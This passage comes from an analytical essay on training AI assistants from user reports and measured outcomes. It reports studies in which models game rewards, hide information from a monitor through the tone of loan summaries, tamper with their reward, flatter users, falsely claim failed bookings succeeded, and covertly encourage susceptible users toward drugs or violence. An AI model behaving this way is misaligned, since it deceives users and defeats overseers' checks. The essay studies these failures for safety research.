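Telling the learning system what the evaluator can see and what she believes helps only partly. In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right answer. In the installation example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons between logs can reveal whether the evaluator minds the suppression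 when the installation succeeds.

Measured signals could fill some of these gaps, which is a point in favour of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Mildly raised blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a user can't report on it, but a cuff can measure it. However, in the two-level scheme, the user's reports determine how much the cuff's readings count. Suppose the assistant recommends less salt. Her blood pressure falls without her noticing, her dinners taste worse, and her monthly report drops by half a point. The outer level then learns that pursuing lower blood pressure leads to worse reports, so it reduces that signal's weight.

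The instrument is accurate here, but the scheme learns to ignore it. Developers could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for blood pressure, on the advice of doctors who know its effects over twenty years. That would put an advance judgement back into the reward, and in this case the judgement would probably be right.

### Late outcomes and untried alternatives

Even a symptom the user would certainly notice may come too late. The developers of RLHS work out how much a limited view of the future matters. If γ again sets how much the future counts, and a rater sees N steps of consequences, then her comparison of two assistants is wrong by at most

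γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0. The error shrinks exponentially as N grows, but how soon it becomes small depends on how much the user cares about the distant future.

If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a reward's weight halves about every week, and thirty days of hindsight reduce the largest possible error from 9 to about 0.4. With γ = 0.99, the weight halves about every ten weeks, and the same thirty days reduce that error only from 99 to about 73. A monthly report may therefore be enough to judge advice about sleep, but it would be much less useful for judging advice on saving for retirement.

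Simulation could show the user later years without the wait, but she would then be evaluating the simulator's forecast instead of her own. This may still be an improvement, since a good simulator could use far more information than she has and need not be designed to sell her anything. But a simulator would have the least data on unfamiliar strategies, the kind that Silver and Sutton most want to discover.

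A report also describes only what happened, and the user may not know what she missed. One of the RLHS chatbots trained with partial hindsight served a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and it had the racks, so she had no reason to complain. By the experiment's measure, her purchase was worth 770/950, or about 0.81, of what it could have been.

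The developers conceded that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. In ordinary use, comparing many users who received different advice would help. If users sent to the cheaper dishwasher report slightly higher satisfaction, the system can learn this even though no individual user knows about the alternative. But it needs enough reports to detect the difference, and some users must already have been recommended the cheaper one.

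### What people remember

Even a user who isn't missing any information may misjudge an experience she has lived through. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose gradually to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. About half the students had the long trial first, and none knew that the trials would differ in length.

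The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and some more.

The students had also turned a dial throughout to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute felt the same. The average then dropped by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra half minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort dropped by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. The dial didn't cause the effect, since 24 of 37 people chose the long trial in a repeat without it.

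Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end pattern. People tend to judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. An episode with discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8 has a peak and an end of 8, so its peak-end average is 8. Adding a fourth period rated 4 lowers that average to 6, although total discomfort rises from 15 to 19. In an earlier study, people judged the longer of these two series to be much less unpleasant.

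The pattern also appeared in patients having a colonoscopy. They rated their pain every minute, then evaluated the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but length had no significant effect on the evaluations, whereas pain at the worst and final moments predicted them well. The doctors and nurses who watched made the same error when they judged the patients' discomfort.

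Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students willingly accepted thirty more seconds of cold in exchange for a gentler ending. Nothing the students said suggested such a trade, and it is hard to believe that anyone offered a dry towel after a minute would have kept their hand in the water. On average, the students remembered correctly which trial had been longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose, so their choice was not mainly a failure of memory.

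A monthly satisfaction report is the same type of judgement about a much longer episode. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that people always neglect duration, and a month may work differently from ninety seconds. If the pattern carries over, an assistant trained on these reports would learn to give users easy final days, whether or not their months improved. It could learn this without intending to deceive anyone, because months that ended well would get better reports.

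The dial tracked the students' discomfort better than their choices did. A system that added up the dial's readings would have counted the long trial as worse. But if the students' later evaluations had set the weights, the system would have learned that total discomfort hardly matters and the final reading matters a great deal. As with blood pressure, a good measurement loses its influence when its weight is learned from flawed reports.

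Asking users at random moments during the month would avoid much of this. A person who reports on only the last half hour has little to remember, and she isn't judging a period of weeks whose length she might neglect. But she may find it harder to say whether the month as a whole was worthwhile. Whether her reports on single moments matter more than her judgment of the month depends on whether satisfaction is the right thing to ask about.

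### Judgements that designers still have to make

Users' reports on an outcome can depend on when they are asked, so someone has to choose the timing. In the RLHS experiments, chatbots got opposite incentives depending on whether customers rated them before or after learning the outcome. A language tutor that asks its students each Friday will hear about that week's lessons. If it waits until the exam, it will hear about the result, and if it waits another year, it will hear from people who have had time to use the language or forget it.

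The wording of a question also affects whether users judge the assistant ("How satisfied are you with the service?") or the outcome ("How have you been sleeping?"). And designers choose which quantities to measure before they know which ones will matter. All of these are advance judgements, so the scheme does not eliminate them.

Relying on reported outcomes changes what a designer has to judge in advance, and so what she can get wrong. If she decides to ask users about their sleep every month, she has to judge that sleep is important, but she doesn't have to predict which advice will improve it. Choosing what to measure therefore restricts the system much less than approving each action would. If she finds that she has asked the wrong question, she can change it, as long as it hasn't already led to serious harm.

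### Approval before acting

Judging an action in advance can prevent harm that outcome reports would record only after it had happened. For some actions, that advantage outweighs any loss of accuracy. HeartSteps's rule against messaging people who may be driving is one such advance judgement, and the program should not have to learn it from reports of car accidents.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into the training method that Byrnes finds too limiting. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of counting all future rewards, MONA trains the system to maximise only

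rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the current action and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later on. The overseer can look as far ahead as she likes, but she must not base her approval on what actually happened. The system can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks sensible to her when it is taken.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action is not wrong by itself but sets up an unearned reward later. Under MONA the early action gets no credit for the later reward, so training does not reinforce the plan. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice that the plan is bad, as long as she sees no particular merit in its first step.

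They tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA as for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its programs failed on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

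In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised it, and it scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's decisions stayed the same.

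The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it is weak evidence that monitoring caused the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still concealed it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

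The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The game ended once a camera detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. Agents with an intermediate planning horizon could also do the task without cheating, even when the overseer's approval was quite inaccurate.

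### When approval depends on outcomes

A further experiment with the loans is directly relevant to hindsight feedback. The researchers based approval of each summary on what happened next instead of on the overseer's opinion. A separate, unchanging copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The cheating came back, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to take nationality into account.

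Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback, and mention RLHS by way of contrast. They prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and address misleading single answers by other means. The two sets of experiments are compatible because they concern different errors. The television chatbot misled customers within a conversation, and revealing the facts exposed this. The loan model's decisions matched the data, so revealing the outcome made it look good. The fault was in how it reached those decisions, which the outcome score did not measure. This was an evaluation error in the sense used above, and hindsight does not remove such errors.

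MONA does not remove the prediction error. Its designers acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well, and that the method cannot eliminate sycophancy. An overseer who approved the television chatbot's answers without checking the facts would train it to mislead her in individual answers. MONA also depends on steps small enough for the overseer to judge, because a single step could contain a whole harmful plan.

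Silver and Sutton would object most to MONA's loss of capability. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to expert commentators but turned out to be brilliant (move 37 of the second game). Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA. They deliberately accept this limit, which is the one Silver and Sutton complain about. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be a discovery or a way of cheating, and people may be unable to tell which.

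The overseer can raise the limit on the system's performance by asking the system to explain its proposal or by having a team of researchers study it. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA system could greatly outperform people. In early 2025, they thought the method was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, because developers could still detect and correct cheating. They offered it as preparation for more capable systems.

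How much to rely on judgements made in advance, rather than on reported outcomes, depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose experts reject an unusual piece of advice, and they are right nine times out of ten. If the advice works, the user gains a point a week for a year. If it fails, the user loses 5 points once, and the advice stops after the user reports the outcome. Trying it gains 0.1 × 52 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.7 points on average, so the experts' veto would do more harm than good. If the user would lose 500 points from a failure instead, trying the advice loses about 445 points on average, and the user can't recover them by reporting the outcome later.

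A fitness assistant could experiment with the timing of its messages while a doctor approves any change in medication. Dividing actions this way still requires judging in advance the worst harm each could do, although it is often easier to see that a change in medication could be dangerous than to predict whether it will help.

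## Whether a system can raise user reports without serving the user

A user's reports can improve because her life has improved or because something else has influenced them. Whether a system gains by influencing the reports depends on whether they are used only to set the weights in the reward function or are part of what the system learns to increase.

### How selection can inflate reports

An assistant trained only on measured signals has no direct reason to seek good reports. But the separate procedure that adjusts the weights favours any that lead to better reports, for whatever reason.

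Take the user who divides her energy between activity, a, and sleep, s, and add a third signal, c, for the time she spends chatting with the assistant, which pays her compliments. All three draw on the same energy:

a² + s² + c² ≤ 100

The user's health is 0.6a + 0.8s, where a is activity and s is sleep. Compliments in chat (c) put her in a good mood, so her report is 0.6a + 0.8s + c, on a scale with no upper limit. If chat has no weight, the best combination she can get is 6 of activity and 8 of sleep, and her health and her report are both 10. Her report is highest when the weights are 0.25 for activity, 0.33 for sleep and 0.42 for chat, which raise it to 14.1 but lower her health to 7.1.

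The assistant pursued chat only because its reward included chat. Similarly, breeders who keep the puppies that buyers find most appealing will end up with appealing dogs, even though the dogs never intended to be appealing.

This kind of inflation is easier to stop than a deliberate attempt to please. If the developers notice it, they can remove chat from the reward, and the assistant will not look for another way to flatter the user. One user's monthly reports are also too few to select for anything subtle. Reports from ten thousand users might be enough, though, and a reward network that reads whole conversations could learn to reward flattery even if nobody listed it as a signal.

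### Planning around future weights

A system that plans past the next change of weights has a reason of its own to influence reports. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when a reinforcement learner gains by interfering with its own reward. Write r(sₜ; wₜ) for the reward in situation sₜ under the weights in force at time t. An ordinary agent maximises

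Σₜ r(sₜ; wₜ)

so it gains from any change in the weights that makes later rewards easier to earn. The alternative is an agent that, at time k, scores the whole future with the weights it has now:

Σₜ r(sₜ; wₖ)

This agent gains nothing from being rewarded by an easier standard next month. Next month's weights may still matter to its goals, because they will determine how it behaves then.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. One square represents the user, who corrects the reward function when the agent passes it. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on other squares. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function and foresees the effect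 of a correction avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that judges plans the same way but ignores that effect doesn't avoid the user or change the reward function itself, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

The fitness assistant could follow any of these patterns. An ordinary agent would try to persuade the user that sleep doesn't matter, since honest help earns more reward at w = 1 than at w = 0.43. An agent that wanted to preserve its current reward would steer her towards reports that kept w at 0.43, even if she had good reason to want a change. The third agent would plan as if w would always be 0.43, so it would have no incentive to influence her reports.

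Because of that indifference, the agent would not protect its reward from an accident or a malicious user, or prepare for a foreseeable change. Agents that learn about a fixed but unknown goal can prepare for such changes, but Everitt and colleagues warn that these agents might interrogate the user forcefully to learn faster.

Indifference also depends on assumptions, including that the weights affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the app displays the weights, and the user goes to bed earlier when she sees that sleep counts for more. The assistant could then gain by steering the weights to change her bedtime.

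These results describe ideal agents, and trained agents may behave differently. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the choice of algorithm matters. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow it, so it may ignore a future change of reward. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent takes next, may account for such changes. Developers could also end each training episode before the weights change, so that the agent received no reward for trying to influence them. This would be hard to combine with the continuous learning that Silver and Sutton want.

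The outer level can select an agent for producing inflated reports even if the agent has no interest in its future weights, as in the chat example. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing interference still leaves the problem of specifying a good reward.

### When the report is part of the reward

Scoring the future with current weights gives no protection if the reward already increases with good reports, or if the reports are the only real reward, as in the reading given in Silver and Sutton's footnote. In either case, the assistant can increase its reward by manipulating the user, without changing the weights.

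Everitt and colleagues group this with other ways of feeding false information to a reward function. In another version of their grid, the agent can cover its view with pictures of diamonds. As a remedy, they discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. An assistant that had attached the step counter to a paint shaker would believe that its user was sitting down, so it would earn no reward.

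The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the beliefs would have to include what matters. An agent that learns by predicting its future observations has reason to keep track of something only if some observation could reveal it. If the assistant observes only the user's reports, and high blood pressure never affects them, its beliefs may contain nothing about her blood pressure.

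### The GPT-4o update

Large companies have already trained assistants on their users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

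OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of more recent data, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

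Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' reaction. This trial worked like the outer level of the two-level scheme, since users' approval decided which reward the company kept. It could not catch the sycophancy, because the users who tried the model liked agreement, as did the users whose ratings had trained it.

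OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It reported no results from doing so. In the fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials went well. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

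### Meta's experiment with hearts

A Meta team varied a single weight in a chatbot's reward, whereas OpenAI changed several things at once. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand receives one. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its prediction to the chatbot's reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

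| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and the version that weighted hearts most sometimes said it turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

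The helpfulness score predicts the preferences of paid annotators, so it is an advance judgement of the kind Silver and Sutton distrust. They could argue that users know better than annotators what helps them. The drop is also modest. If the scores follow the usual formula for comparisons, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But a chatbot that answers a greeting with a farewell probably helps no one. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on it rewarded accuracy only weakly.

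Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Returning is some evidence that users are satisfied, but people also return to things that don't benefit them.

The three versions amount to a very small outer search over the weight on hearts. A search scored on hearts alone would have selected 0.3. Han and colleagues preferred 0.1 because they also looked at helpfulness and read the conversations.

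Both companies put users' reactions into the reward itself, so neither case tests a system in which reports only set the weights. Both cases still show that people who choose between rewards need evidence besides the reactions they are trying to improve.

### Targeting the users who can be influenced

Training on users' thumbs and hearts produced flattery and needless farewells. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for worse behavior, using other language models to simulate the users so that nobody would be harmed. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, on the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

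In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight, but the tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted approval for taking drugs, stealing or being violent, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

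These users all gave high ratings to bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible. When 2 per cent were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

An average satisfaction score would not reveal that a system is targeting a few users. Suppose that 98 users out of 100 report 8 whatever happens, and that the other two report 6 when they get honest advice and 10 when they get encouragement. Encouraging those two instead of advising them honestly raises the average from 7.96 to 8.04, which an outer level would record as a slight improvement.

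A third setting comes closer to outcome reports. Simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings in the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. The users reported what had happened to them in the simulation, but before the harm had time to appear. Williams and colleagues concede that the details of this set-up are unrealistic.

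The experiments are poor evidence of how often manipulation would occur, because real users might be harder to influence than simulated ones and the researchers had picked situations in which they expected trouble. They are better evidence that training can lead a model to manipulate users, since the model behaved well at first in nearly every case and the method searched only by random variation. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

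The researchers also had a model trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of why the model gave the advice. But it suggests that asking an assistant to explain its advice would be a poor way to catch the problem.

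### Users who prefer the flattering answer

A system can influence a user's report without tricking the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

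People who talked to the approving version came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They called it objective about as often as the others did.

The study compared the approving chatbot with one told to disapprove, so it cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The differences might have been smaller if the comparison had been with a neutral chatbot. The study also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. But the approving chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 such models 2,000 posts from an online forum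 where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

The results also held up in the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying the advice came from an AI reduced the effect.

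These participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation. Nobody asked them a month later whether the friendship had survived, so we don't know whether their reports on the outcome would have favoured the critical chatbot. Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't submit a report.

### Limits on the weight of feedback

One defence is to keep the weight on feedback small. In a simple reward of 0.7h + 0.1l, where h is helpfulness and l is the users' predicted reaction, a trick increases the reward only if it raises l by more than seven times as much as it lowers h. If the weight on l is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 2.3 times. A low weight therefore rules out tricks that make replies much less helpful, but not those that barely affect helpfulness. This fits Meta's results, in which a weight of 0.1 avoided the endless farewells but still nearly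 tripled the share of replies containing "bye". Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this.

If reports only set the weights, developers can instead limit how far reports can move each weight. Holding the weight on chat to 0.1 in the earlier example would keep the user's health at 9.9. But developers would have to know beforehand that chat was the signal to limit.

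### Later reports

Delaying the user's report helps when the user will learn the truth in the meantime. A traveller who rates a booking assistant after going to the airport will not praise it for a ticket that doesn't exist, and the experiments with hindsight feedback found the same with televisions. But someone who has just started smoking may not learn how it has affected their health for thirty years.

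Even after waiting, developers may still reward flattery if they measure how many users return, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the approving chatbot. Long-term measures are also harder to learn from. Han and colleagues could predict changes in the rate of hearts very accurately from a new model's replies, but they warn that signals such as whether users stay can be much harder to model.

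A longer wait also gives a system that plans ahead more time to influence the user before she reports. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone else judge the outcome. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it cannot exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But the reason for asking the user was that she knows her own life, and an outside judge knows less about it.

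### Independent audits

An auditor could check facts that the reports leave out, such as the user's blood pressure or whether a booking exists. Finding a manipulated user to examine may be fairly easy unless manipulation is very rare. If an assistant manipulates 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if it manipulates one user in ten thousand, the auditor would need to sample about 30,000 users for the same chance.

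The auditor then has to recognise the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran their harmful models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. A language model that was given the training conversations detected open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler steering. Audits therefore have to cover the kinds of users and conversations that the assistant was trained on, which outsiders can do only if the company gives them access.

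Using an auditor's verdicts for training can make harmful behaviour harder to find. When Williams and colleagues had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding general safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

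Keeping the verdicts out of training avoids this, provided a bad verdict can stop a release. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was off, but the company released the model anyway. A developer who retrains after each failed audit until a version passes is also selecting for whatever passes the audit. This selection is much weaker than in training, because a company might run a few audits while training uses thousands of ratings, but it grows stronger with every attempt.

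## Whether the weights can be corrected before harm is done

A complaint or a failed audit protects users only if somebody changes the reward soon enough. Silver and Sutton think the reward would respond to signs of human concern long before a disaster. Nobody has tested this on the agents they have in mind, but a mathematical model describes when repeated correction works, and social media companies have adjusted the weights in systems that millions of people use.

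### What a fixed reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, all of which a person cares about. Her utility, U, rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. She gives a robot a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot gradually changes the world to increase the proxy.

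Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

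Suppose the ranking starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the system treats the attributes within each pair equally, it passes through these states:

| | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
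| Gains used up | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete proxy works well up to the second row. A designer who evaluated the system at that point would see that the proxy and the true utility had risen together, and might reasonably leave it running. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that every pair eventually leads to a loss.

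In this example the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. The paper's main theorem covers worlds in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. When this condition holds, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy without driving utility down in this way.

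Diminishing returns are the usual reason that optimizing a proxy eventually lowers utility. Suppose utility is revenue (a) plus well-being (d), and the constraint is a² + d ≤ 100. A system that rewards only revenue can raise a from 5 to 10, which lowers d from 75 to 0 and utility from 80 to 10. At a = 20, well-being is −300 and utility is −280. Each extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last, but the reward keeps rising with revenue, so the system has no incentive to stop.

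### When updating the proxy works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene. At intervals of length δ, she looks at everything that has happened and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee her any benefit, because the robot might increase an attribute in the proxy by 0.01 while reducing one outside it by 100. If she has to prepare for the worst, her best choice is to switch it off immediately.

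They therefore assume that the robot is efficient. It may lower an omitted attribute to free resources for the proxy, but it doesn't waste anything. They also define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much utility she gains per unit of resources spent on it. At the start of the example, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so shifting resources to the first pair is worthwhile.

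With an efficient robot, and with smooth utility and constraint functions that have no increasing returns, each update is certain to improve on the current state if:

- the proxy mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and these are strictly higher than all the others;
- the proxy values those attributes exactly as she does, given the current levels of the rest;
- the robot moves at a speed below ε, and everything within a distance εδ of the current state lies in the region where a higher proxy still means higher utility.

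She must also remain able to change the proxy, which the robot must not hinder.

The speed limit can determine whether designers review the recommender in time to correct it. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each rise by 0.5 a week. The recommender is at its best after eight weeks, so designers who review it every four weeks can stop it there. It reaches its worst after about twelve weeks, so designers who review it twice a year will find it at its worst. A recommender that moved ten times as fast would pass its best point in less than six days, so even monthly reviews would come too late.

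The guarantee can also stop holding before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a utility of 19.2. The designers would like to raise the first three at the expense of well-being. But if the proxy can include only revenue and engagement quality, the robot might take the resources from diversity instead, which would lower utility.

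Holding the omitted attributes fixed would solve this. If the robot leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, any gain in a correctly specified proxy is a gain in utility, no matter how long the robot runs. The designers could then put diversity and well-being in the proxy and let the robot bring each to 5.8 while the other two attributes stay fixed, which raises utility to 19.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this with the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

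These results support Silver and Sutton's view that a reward can be incomplete and still do good if people keep revising it. However, the person in the model has far more information than a satisfaction score provides. She sees the whole state, including well-being, and knows which attributes are now worth most for the resources they use. She also replaces the proxy before it starts to do harm, whereas a user who complains when she feels worse does so after the harm has started.

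### A reward that includes everything

A reward can also include every attribute but weight them badly. This case is closer to the two-level scheme once users have listed all their concerns. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute a person cares about but trade them off at different rates than she would. The paper calls a proxy η-catastrophic if maximising it with ever greater power is certain to bring true value down to η or lower.

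When the possible states are bounded, such a proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to her. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the recommender example, its worst points have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, which gives a utility of 10 instead of 20. For the user who divides her energy between activity and sleep, the worst point is all activity, which she would rate 6 instead of 10. Listing every attribute therefore limits how far her utility can fall, but it can still fall a long way. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards that increase with both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

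Another of their theorems is more worrying for a plan that relies on complaints. Suppose developers can check that a system's values differ noticeably from people's values in only a tiny fraction of situations. However small that fraction, there is a set of values that passes the check and still ranks the worst possible state highest. It matches human values except for a narrow spike at that state. Users would have had no reason to complain, because ordinary use would almost never have come near that state.

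Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such values exist, not how likely training is to produce them. They think the most natural results of a strict check would be well aligned. This seems plausible, since a spike at exactly the worst point would be an odd thing for a network to learn. As a precaution, they suggest systems that pick from, say, the best tenth of actions instead of always taking the best one. Such a system might be easier to redirect once people discovered an error.

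### Surveys in a working recommender

On a large commercial platform, Google has tested a reward that combines measured behaviour with user reports. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reinforcement learning recommender whose reward depended only on engagement, such as clicks and time spent. But in more than two million survey responses, people who had finished the same share of an item often differed widely in how satisfied they were.

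The platform asks users to rate a recently viewed item from 1 to 5. Only about 2 per cent respond, so there is one rating for every few thousand interactions. The researchers trained a network to predict the probability that a user would have given a 4 or a 5, and multiplied the engagement reward by that probability. They set the reward to zero if the probability was below 0.75.

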